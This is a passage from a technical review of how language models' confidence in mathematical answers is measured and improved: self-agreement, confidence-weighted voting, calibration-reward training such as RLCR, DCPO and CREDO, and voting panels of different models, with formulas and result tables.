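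They also collected new samples from five open models of the Qwen and Gemma families, using one prompt and one set-up throughout. For every model, $\phi$ was about 1 on both tests, and a stable preference explained essentially all of the agreement. This doesn't prove that the prompts caused the gap for GPT-4.1, because the model family and the sampling method changed together.

When a model's answers agree because of a stable preference for one answer, more samples with the same prompt only measure that preference more precisely, so 500 matching answers are barely better evidence of correctness than 50. If the preferred answer changes with the prompt, asking the question in several wordings might expose a mistake that repetition would not, although neither study tested this.

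Agreement still carries some information. In the analysis by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, the AUROC of self-agreement was between 0.61 and 0.85.

### Voting weighted by token confidence

A plain majority vote counts a hesitant solution as much as a firm one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, combined repeated sampling with token probabilities to change that. Their confidence at position $i$ is

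$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

where the sum covers the $k$ most likely tokens. This rises when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. Averaging over a solution gives it a weight $C_t$, and each answer $a$ receives the total weight of the solutions that reach it:

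$$V(a) = \sum_{t:\ \text{answer}(t)=a} C_t$$

Averaging confidence over a long solution can hide a passage where confidence is low. Fu and colleagues therefore also tried averaging over only the last 2,048 tokens, or over the least confident tenth of the passages. They either weighted all the solutions by confidence or discarded the less confident ones before the vote. The table shows accuracy on AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), each with 30 problems, using 512 solutions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI.

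| Model | Contest | One solution | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote among the top 10% (last 2,048 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
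| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting votes by confidence achieved almost nothing on its own. If a wrong answer has 60% of the votes and the right one 40%, the right one wins only if its solutions have more than 1.5 times the average confidence of the others, and the confidence values rarely differ that much. The gains came from keeping only the most confident tenth of the solutions. This helped DeepSeek-8B a lot, made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B, and had mixed results for GPT-OSS-120B, which lost four points on HMMT. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong solutions. With 30 problems, both the gain and the loss for GPT-OSS-120B amount to about one problem.

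The method is more dependable for saving computation. Fu and colleagues abandoned each solution as soon as its confidence dropped below a threshold, and stopped generating solutions once one answer had 95% of the weighted vote. This used up to 85% fewer tokens than a full majority vote, usually with similar or better accuracy.

Later work confirms that the benefit depends on the model. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit two overlapping bell curves to the confidence values of the solutions to each problem and treat the higher-confidence group as probably right. They use the lower-confidence group to identify a likely wrong answer, remove solutions with that answer from the higher group, and take a vote among the remaining solutions. With 128 solutions per problem, accuracy on HMMT 2025 rose from 69.1% with a plain majority vote to 82.6% for DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter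 model, but only from 62.1% to 64.4% for Qwen3-32B. On AIME 2025 the gains were 5.2 and 1.7 points, respectively. A weakness of the method is that it produces a higher-confidence group for every problem, even when all the solutions are wrong.

Token confidence can also fail to separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plots token confidence over the course of 32 solutions to each of three AIME 2024 problems, and the curves for right and wrong solutions overlap heavily. This test is harder than the one on GSM8K, where confidence may differ between right and wrong solutions partly because some problems are easier than others.

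### Questions with several right answers

All these uses of self-agreement assume that correct samples give the same answer. But a request for a prime number between 100 and 120 has five correct answers: 101, 103, 107, 109 and 113. If 20 samples contain each of them four times, every sample is correct, yet self-agreement is 20%.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 12,000 questions that have one, two, four or six right answers. One of the six subject areas is mathematics, with questions such as this one about primes. The other five cover facts about subjects such as awards, rivers and languages. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B.

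| Number of right answers | Accuracy | Self-agreement | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 77.0% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 75.5% |

Self-agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer, but on questions with six, the model was right more often and its answers agreed much less. P(True), which scores a single answer, hardly changed, but it was too high throughout. Self-agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and six for the 8-billion one, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and alternates among them. Self-agreement is also worse at ranking answers when a test mixes different kinds of questions, since a low score can mean either that the model is guessing or that it has several good answers.

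Wang, Ni and colleagues propose measuring confidence by adding up the probabilities of the different sampled answers instead of using only the top answer's share. This restores the confidence lost when several right answers split the probability between them. The total would also be high when a model concentrates its probability on several wrong answers.

School and contest problems are written to have one answer, but research questions often have more than one. A request for a counterexample, a construction or a better bound than the known one can have many correct answers, and two valid proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common. If a model gives different counterexamples in different samples, the disagreement is no reason to doubt them, and testing each one directly is usually more informative than counting how often it appears.

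## Training experiments that change how confident models are

Most reasoning models learn mathematics through training that rewards right answers and ignores confidence. Several research groups have added confidence to the reward. Their models are usually much better calibrated on problems like those they trained on, but less so on other subjects.

### Rewarding only right answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of solutions to each problem, often eight. A solution gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

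$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

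A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore earns 0 whether the model gives it 95% confidence or 10%, and so does "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a reward encourages confident guessing.

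Confidence can rise during training even when the reward includes no penalty for uncertainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They attribute this to training repeatedly shifting probability towards solutions that have earned a reward, until the model is nearly certain of one of them. The model can then be just as certain on a new problem where that solution fails.

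Whether calibration gets worse depends on the subject. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence before and after ordinary training on mathematics. The results are from Damani and colleagues, from Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, and from Wang, Luo and colleagues. The tests on other subjects consist mostly of factual questions.

| Study | Model | Mathematics, before | After | Other subjects, before | After |
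|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

In all five cases, ECE fell on mathematics and rose on other subjects. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 5 to 26 points, which brought it closer to the models' already high confidence. On other subjects, accuracy rose by at most 5 points and fell in three of the five cases.

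### RLCR: a penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence $q$ with its answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual 1 or 0, written $z$:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

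The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so a model does best by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27 and stating 1 earns 0.20. A model that states the true probability earns $p^2$ on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with the reward for right answers, a logarithmic penalty can favor this strategy. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the best average score, but it has no upper limit. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model reports 60%, it gets 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong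 answer at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids this problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough. With the Brier penalty, a reward of 1 is enough.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection. For each problem, the model writes a solution, an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence score. The results below are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math problems not used in training.

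| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary, with a separate confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence ranked answers slightly worse than chance. RLCR improved both calibration and ranking. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained only to predict whether the first copy's answers were right, had the same ECE as RLCR and ranked the answers better, but this method requires running two models. RLCR reached the second copy's AUROC after a warm-up on 500 solutions for which DeepSeek-R1 had written the analysis of doubts, but the warm-up lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

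The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, asking an ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it.

### DCPO: separate signals for reasoning and confidence

GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a solution, so under RLCR a badly chosen confidence also affects how the model learns to reason. A right solution with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong solution with that confidence.

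Ma, Wen and colleagues separate the two signals in a method called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). The tokens of the solution learn only from whether the answer is right. The tokens of the confidence learn from a reward of $-|q - t|$, with the target

$$t = \lambda\,\bar r + (1-\lambda)\,z$$

The group's success rate $\bar r$ makes the target less noisy than a single 1 or 0. If six of eight solutions are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right solution and 0.375 for a wrong one.

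But an absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. If a particular solution in this example has a 60% chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.875 earns a higher expected reward than reporting 0.6 or any other value. Even a model that learned to maximize this reward perfectly could be miscalibrated.

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems, with the model's long reasoning mode switched off. All the figures below use stated confidence.

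| Test set | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Ordinary | 88.0% | 0.105 | 0.48 |
| MATH-500 | RLCR | 90.2% | 0.051 | 0.78 |
| MATH-500 | DCPO | 90.2% | 0.049 | 0.86 |
| AIME 2024 | Ordinary | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024 | RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.82 |
| AIME 2024 | DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.91 |
| AIME 2025 | Ordinary | 28.3% | 0.593 | 0.57 |
| AIME 2025 | RLCR | 24.1% | 0.134 | 0.62 |
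| AIME 2025 | DCPO | 28.3% | 0.130 | 0.95 |

Models trained with DCPO were about as accurate as models trained the ordinary way, and their confidence was far better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Models trained with RLCR were nearly as well calibrated as those trained with DCPO, but they solved about three fewer problems on AIME 2024 and about one fewer on AIME 2025.

### CREDO: a readout instead of a written number

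RLCR and DCPO both have the model write its confidence as text, and the written numbers cluster on a few values. In September 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduced CREDO (confidence readout), which adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the solution, the software takes the network's raw scores for the two tokens, $z_H$ and $z_L$, and computes

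$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.6, the confidence is 0.80. Nothing is sampled, so $c$ can take any value between 0 and 1. It also changes smoothly with the network's weights, so the training software can calculate directly how to adjust them to bring $c$ closer to its target. When the model writes its confidence as a number, training can only sample a value and reward it. CREDO mixes individual and group results in its target, as DCPO does, but uses the squared error. When training the answers, it also gives extra weight to solutions where confidence and outcome disagree, such as confident mistakes.

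The paper compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, trained on 9,500 DeepScaleR problems, with three runs per method. The AIME columns are averages over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 ECE | MATH-500 AUROC | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.12 | 0.66 | 18% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary | 94% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 51% | 0.35 | 0.83 |
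| RLCR | 93% | 0.08 | 0.84 | 47% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DCPO | 94% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| CREDO | 95% | 0.05 | 0.93 | 58% | 0.14 | 0.96 |

The model given ordinary training had the best ECE on MATH-500, where always reporting high confidence is nearly correct, but the worst AUROC of the four trained models. CREDO did best on every AIME measure. Across all seven mathematics sets, 98.6% of the most confident half of CREDO's answers were right, compared with 92.7% after ordinary training.

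DCPO's results vary a great deal between studies. Its ECE on AIME 2024 was 0.19 in the original paper, 0.28 in this comparison and 0.08 in the experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues, although all three studies trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR problems. This is a reason for some caution about comparisons in which a method's inventors reimplement competing methods, including the one that CREDO leads.

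Two further tests suggest that an ordinarily trained model contains more information about whether its answers are correct than its written confidence shows. Replacing the written number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, raised the model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 without retraining, though ECE barely changed. In a single run, a small predictor attached to a model trained only for accuracy had an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.90, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.93. CREDO's accuracy in that run was higher, 75% compared with 70%.

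### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR provides the best evidence on this, because five groups have compared it with ordinary training. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics, with rows ordered from the largest loss to the largest gain. The test sets differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
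| Lee and Lee | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, trained on code | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 66.3% |
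| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0% | 49.4% |

These experiments lower accuracy more often than they raise it, but the loss is often small. Some of the loss may come simply from asking the model to state its confidence. In the work of Ma, Wen and colleagues, the ordinarily trained model got 60.4% right when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence.

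Ma, Wen and colleagues think that training a model to be more accurate conflicts with training it to be better calibrated. They argue that right solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more common also raises average confidence, which worsens calibration if the model is already overconfident. But their proof leaves out the effect of the same training step on accuracy. If a step moves 5% of the probability from wrong solutions to right ones, accuracy rises by 5 points and average confidence by at most 5, so overconfidence does not increase. In their experiment, confidence on AIME 2024 rose by about 10 points and accuracy by about 15.

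The calculation by Damani and colleagues shows that the combined reward is highest for a model that is as accurate as possible and honest about its confidence. However, this describes the end point of training, and real training stops well short of that point and learns from noisy samples. Along the way, a penalty for a poorly chosen confidence score can still weaken what the model learns from a good solution. The DCPO experiments support this explanation: when Ma, Wen and colleagues stopped separating the training signals for solutions and confidence, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled from 0.13 to 0.26.

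The models trained on code show the same pattern. On mathematics, they got 56.4% right after ordinary training, 51.5% with RLCR, 54.8% with DCPO and 56.0% with CREDO. CREDO's ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training, so it greatly improved calibration while losing only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The loss of accuracy seems to come from how a method mixes the two signals, not from calibration itself.

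### Old habits of stating confidence

A model can only learn from the confidence values it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues examined three open models before any such training and found that fewer than 5% of their responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

Suppose a model's answers to some kind of problem are right 30% of the time, and it states 0.9 in 98% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 2%. The Brier penalty clearly favours 0.3. But in a group of eight responses, 0.3 has only a 15% chance of appearing even once. Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the average push towards a value is

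$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states the value, $u_i$ is the value's expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all values. In the example the push towards 0.3 is 0.007. If the model stated 0.3 and 0.9 equally often, it would be 0.09, about 13 times as large.

This matches their result from training Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Training shifted the few confidence values the model gave most often, which lowered ECE, but did not spread them out. The model's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a harder set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

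Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 solutions to each training problem and replaced each solution's stated confidence with the average of the problem's success rate and the solution's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then picked 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values and fine-tuned the model on them. They used wrong solutions only to teach low confidence, so that the model wouldn't learn to imitate the reasoning in them.

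With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE on eight mathematics sets fell from 0.14 to 0.09, its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and its accuracy rose by two points. Average ECE and AUROC also improved for the four other training methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried, including DCPO, so the narrow starting habit seems to have limited the methods.

### Harder problems and other subjects

Models trained for calibration are less well calibrated on harder mathematics. In the same experiments, RLCR without the preparation had an ECE of 0.08 on MATH-500 and between 0.20 and 0.23 on the three AIME sets. The model's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones by confidence did not decline in the same way. AUROC was 0.94 on AIME 2024 but 0.62 on MinervaMath, although the model got more than 40% of the answers wrong on both.

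Calibration was worse outside mathematics. RLCR's average ECE rose from 0.14 on mathematics to 0.31 on eight sets of general questions, and reached 0.56 on the factual questions in WebQuestions. Preparing the model with CalibSFT reduced the average on the general questions to 0.18. For Damani and colleagues' RLCR model, ECE rose from 0.10 on mathematics to 0.25 on other subjects, about half the 0.49 of ordinary training. The separate confidence model, which had done well on mathematics, did worse than RLCR on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.33 and an AUROC of 0.55, so training the model itself has an advantage when the questions change.

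CREDO's calibration carried over well between code and mathematics. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.10 after training on mathematics and 0.12 after training on code. Both subjects require long chains of reasoning, so calibration may transfer more easily between them than to factual recall.

All these models are open and have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and most had to finish a solution within about 8,000 tokens. The results may not apply to frontier systems, which are far more accurate and can reason for much longer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that, in single runs of ordinary training, ECE on mathematics was 0.39 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.22 and 0.17 for the larger ones. Stronger models may therefore have less to gain on problems like these, but such experiments don't test their calibration on research problems.

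Each of these methods also needs training problems with known answers. Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer does not require them, but *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that this reward made answers more uniform without a comparable gain in accuracy.

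## Controlled comparisons of panels of different models

A user who can't retrain a model can give a problem to several models instead. In July 2026, Liu published the most detailed measurements of how well such panels work. When all of Liu's models gave the same answer to a mathematical problem, that answer was usually right, though less often on olympiad problems than on school problems. Voting among the models was often less accurate than using the best single model.

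### Choosing among the same twelve solutions

Liu's panel consists of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. In the main experiment, Qwen wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and several methods each picked one. Every method chose from the same 12, so none had the advantage of better solutions.

Self-agreement picks the most common of the 12 answers. In self-scoring, Qwen rates each of its solutions from 0 to 10, and the method picks the one with the highest rating. For the panel method, the other three models each solve the problem once, without seeing Qwen's solutions or each other's. The method then picks the candidate whose answer most of them reached. Ties go to the answer that Qwen gave more often. Liu also tested four verifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to recognize correct solutions. The two Qwen verifiers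 score each step, AceMath scores the whole solution, and ThinkPRM writes out a check of each step.

| Method of choosing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | 36.7% | 33.3% | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Self-scoring | 30.0% | 33.3% | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen verifier, 7B | 33.3% | 33.3% | 92.8% | – | 29.3% |
| Qwen verifier, 72B | 50.0% | 33.3% | 94.6% | – | 32.3% |
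| AceMath, 72B | 56.7% | 36.7% | 95.6% | – | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 33.3% | 36.7% | 93.6% | – | 26.8% |
| Panel | 56.7% | 40.0% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| At least one of the 12 is right | 56.7% | 43.3% | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, Qwen found a right answer at least once for 17 of the 30 problems. The panel picked it out for all 17, and self-agreement did so for 11. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of the panel winning all six problems on which they differed. The gain on OlympiadBench, about 49 of 674 problems, is less likely to be due to chance. On AIME 2025, Liu gives the panel's score as 40.0% in one table, a gain of only two problems, and as 33.3% in another, which would be no gain.

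Self-scoring was never better than self-agreement on these five sets, so Qwen could not detect its own mistakes by rereading its work. AceMath came close to the panel on mathematics but did worse than the panel on science questions, which it was not trained on.

The results were similar when DeepSeek wrote the 12 solutions. The panel was 83.3% accurate on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3% for self-agreement, and 76.9% accurate on OlympiadBench, compared with 72.1%. The two methods tied on AIME 2025.

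### When all four models agree

In a second experiment, all four models, including Qwen, answered each problem once, and the most common answer counted as the panel's. The table shows how often the panel was right when its members agreed. It combines the two AIME years, and its 95% intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from Liu's counts.

| Test set | All four agree | Right when all agree | 95% interval | At least three agree | Right when at least three agree |
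|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98–99% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 98–100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 89–95% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 26.7% | 100% | 79–100% | 45.0% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 13.1% | 76.9% | 56–91% | 31.3% | 69.4% |

The perfect AIME score comes from 16 problems, ten from 2024 and six from 2025, so the true rate could be as low as 79%. At least three models agreed on 27 problems, and their shared answer was right every time, which raises the lower limit to 87%.

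The MATH-500 figure is much firmer, since it comes from 425 unanimous answers, two of which were wrong. (Liu's text contradicts this elsewhere, reporting no unanimous errors among 530 mathematical problems.) Accepting only unanimous answers gives a user much higher accuracy than the panel's overall 95.6%, and leaves only 15% of the problems without an accepted answer.

Liu concludes that unanimous errors are close to zero in mathematics and more common in science, but all four models gave the same wrong answer to 4.0% of problems on OlympiadBench, compared with 3.0% on the science benchmark GPQA. A unanimous answer was still more likely to be correct on OlympiadBench, because the models were unanimously right far more often there.

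The GPQA figure also has problems. Liu read all six unanimous errors and found that two were correct answers in an unexpected format. In a third, the models gave an enthalpy per mole where the answer key had the same quantity per gram. The answers in these examples are free text, although Liu describes the grading as a comparison of option letters. The models may therefore have answered without seeing the four options, which would also explain why the panel got only 36.9% right.

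### Liu's law for unanimous errors

Liu also derived a formula for how a panel should behave, using measured values of the models' average accuracy $a$, the average error correlation $\rho$ between pairs of models, and the probability $s$ that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer.

The formula assumes that each problem has its own probability $p$ of being solved, which is the same for every model. Across problems, $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean $a$. Its spread depends on $k = 1/\rho - 1$. A high correlation gives a small $k$ and a wide spread, so that most problems are either easy for every model or hard for every model. The unanimous-error rate of $M$ models is then

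$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}$$

The product is the all-wrong rate, and $s^M$ is the probability that all the wrong models choose the tempting answer.

Take four models with an accuracy of 0.6, an error correlation of 0.5 and $s = 0.5$. Then $k = 1$, and the all-wrong rate is

$$\frac{0.4}{1} \times \frac{1.4}{2} \times \frac{2.4}{3} \times \frac{3.4}{4} = 0.190$$

Multiplying the chance that all four models are wrong by $0.5^4$ gives a unanimous-error rate of 1.2%. Replacing 0.4 with 0.6 in the product for that chance gives the chance that all four are right, 37.4%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 97% of the time. If wrong models gave the tempting answer 90% of the time instead of 50%, the unanimous-error rate would be 12.5% and a unanimous answer would be right only 75% of the time, with no change in accuracy or correlation.

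For multiple-choice tests, Liu replaces $s$ with a list of probabilities for several tempting answers. With this change, the predicted accuracy of the vote was off by an average of 2.8 percentage points over seven test sets, and the predicted unanimous-error rate by 0.9 points. On the five mathematical sets, the average error in the predicted unanimous-error rate was 1.0 points, little better than the 1.2 points from predicting zero every time. The largest error was on OlympiadBench, where the predicted rate was 2.2% and the measured rate was 4.0%. The AIME sets are too small to test the prediction, since a true rate of 1% would usually produce no unanimous errors in 30 problems.

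The law also overestimated the vote's accuracy on the harder sets, most of all on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53% and the panel got 43%. Liu points out that samples of 30 are noisy enough to explain this. The law may also overestimate because it counts every tie as a win for the right answer, even when four models give four different answers. In the example above, this makes the vote 74% accurate, compared with 68% if ties were broken at random.

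A user has to measure all three inputs on problems with known answers, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough. In Liu's tests, the list of probabilities for tempting answers carried over well from one test set to another, but accuracy and correlation had to be measured on each set.

### How much independence a second model adds

Liu measured error correlation for three kinds of group: repeated samples from one model, three Qwen models of different sizes, and models from different developers.

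| Group | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Same family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Different developers | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Using different models clearly lowers the correlation, but using models from different developers may not lower it much further. On three of the five sets, the Qwen models were slightly less correlated with each other than the models from different developers were. The average correlation is lower for different developers only because of AIME 2024, and without those 30 problems both averages are 0.49. Some of the remaining correlation is due to some problems being harder than others.

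*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition, uses a standard formula to convert a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Using Liu's average correlations, four samples from one model are worth 1.3 independent votes, and four models from different developers are worth 1.7. At a correlation of 0.47, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.1. These figures are rough because they don't account for whether the wrong answers match.

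The same paper tried to make repeated samples from one model more independent by prompting it with different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. No prompt change moved the competition score by more than about 2 points, whereas replacing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it from 31.0 to 39.3. Using a better model therefore seems to help more than varying the prompt, at least for getting more answers right.

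### Better answers, worse ranking

Liu compared panels with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. On AIME 2024, panels of two to four models were 12 to 17 points more accurate, but their agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower). Liu therefore describes a single model's self-agreement as better calibrated, although AUROC measures discrimination rather than calibration.

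A panel's extra right answers may explain both results, because they often have only a narrow vote behind them. Suppose four samples from one model all agree on ten problems, which the model gets right, and only two of the four agree on another 20, which it gets wrong. Its AUROC is then 1. A panel gets the same ten right unanimously and also gets five of the other 20 right, with two votes out of four. It now has 15 right answers instead of ten, but its AUROC falls to 0.83 because those five have the same agreement as its 15 wrong answers.

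On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the panels' accuracy ranged from 0.8 points lower to 3.6 points higher, so the evidence for a large gain at equal accuracy comes mainly from one set of 30 problems.

### The best model in the panel

A vote gives equal weight to answers from weak and strong models. Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the best member when the members differ greatly in strength. On AIME 2024, the four-model panel got 70% right. Removing Claude or Kimi reduced this to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. The panel's four answers also beat 32 samples from Qwen, which got 43.3%, but two of the four came from models that were probably much better than Qwen at these problems.

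*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models on ten benchmarks and worked out how panels of five would have voted. In one typical group of panels, the average member got 65% of questions right. Choosing each panel's most common answer raised this to 77%, but the best member, identified on a separate half of the questions, got 84%.

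A user who knows which model is strongest should therefore usually take its answer and use the others to check it. The vote is more useful when she doesn't know which model to prefer.

### Low AIME scores and newer models

Liu's AIME scores are very low for 2026. In Liu's tests, Qwen3-235B got 33.3% on AIME 2025 by majority vote over 12 solutions, whereas Fu and colleagues measured 71.7% for single solutions from the much smaller Qwen3-32B. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) describes near-perfect AIME scores for frontier models in spring 2026.

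Liu's appendix doesn't explain the gap. It gives the sampling temperature, 0.8 for the 12 solutions and zero for the panel's answers, but doesn't state a length limit for either. The prompt requires numbered steps in a strict format, each ending with a named quantity. The models may have run without their long reasoning modes, or the software may have cut their solutions short. Either would mean that Liu's panel disagreed on many problems that the same models could solve with longer reasoning.

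Liu also tested a stronger panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen. This panel got 90% of AIME 2024 right when it answered directly. When the three new members chose among Qwen's 12 solutions, the results were almost the same as with the original panel. This is unsurprising on AIME 2024, because the original panel had already found every right answer available.

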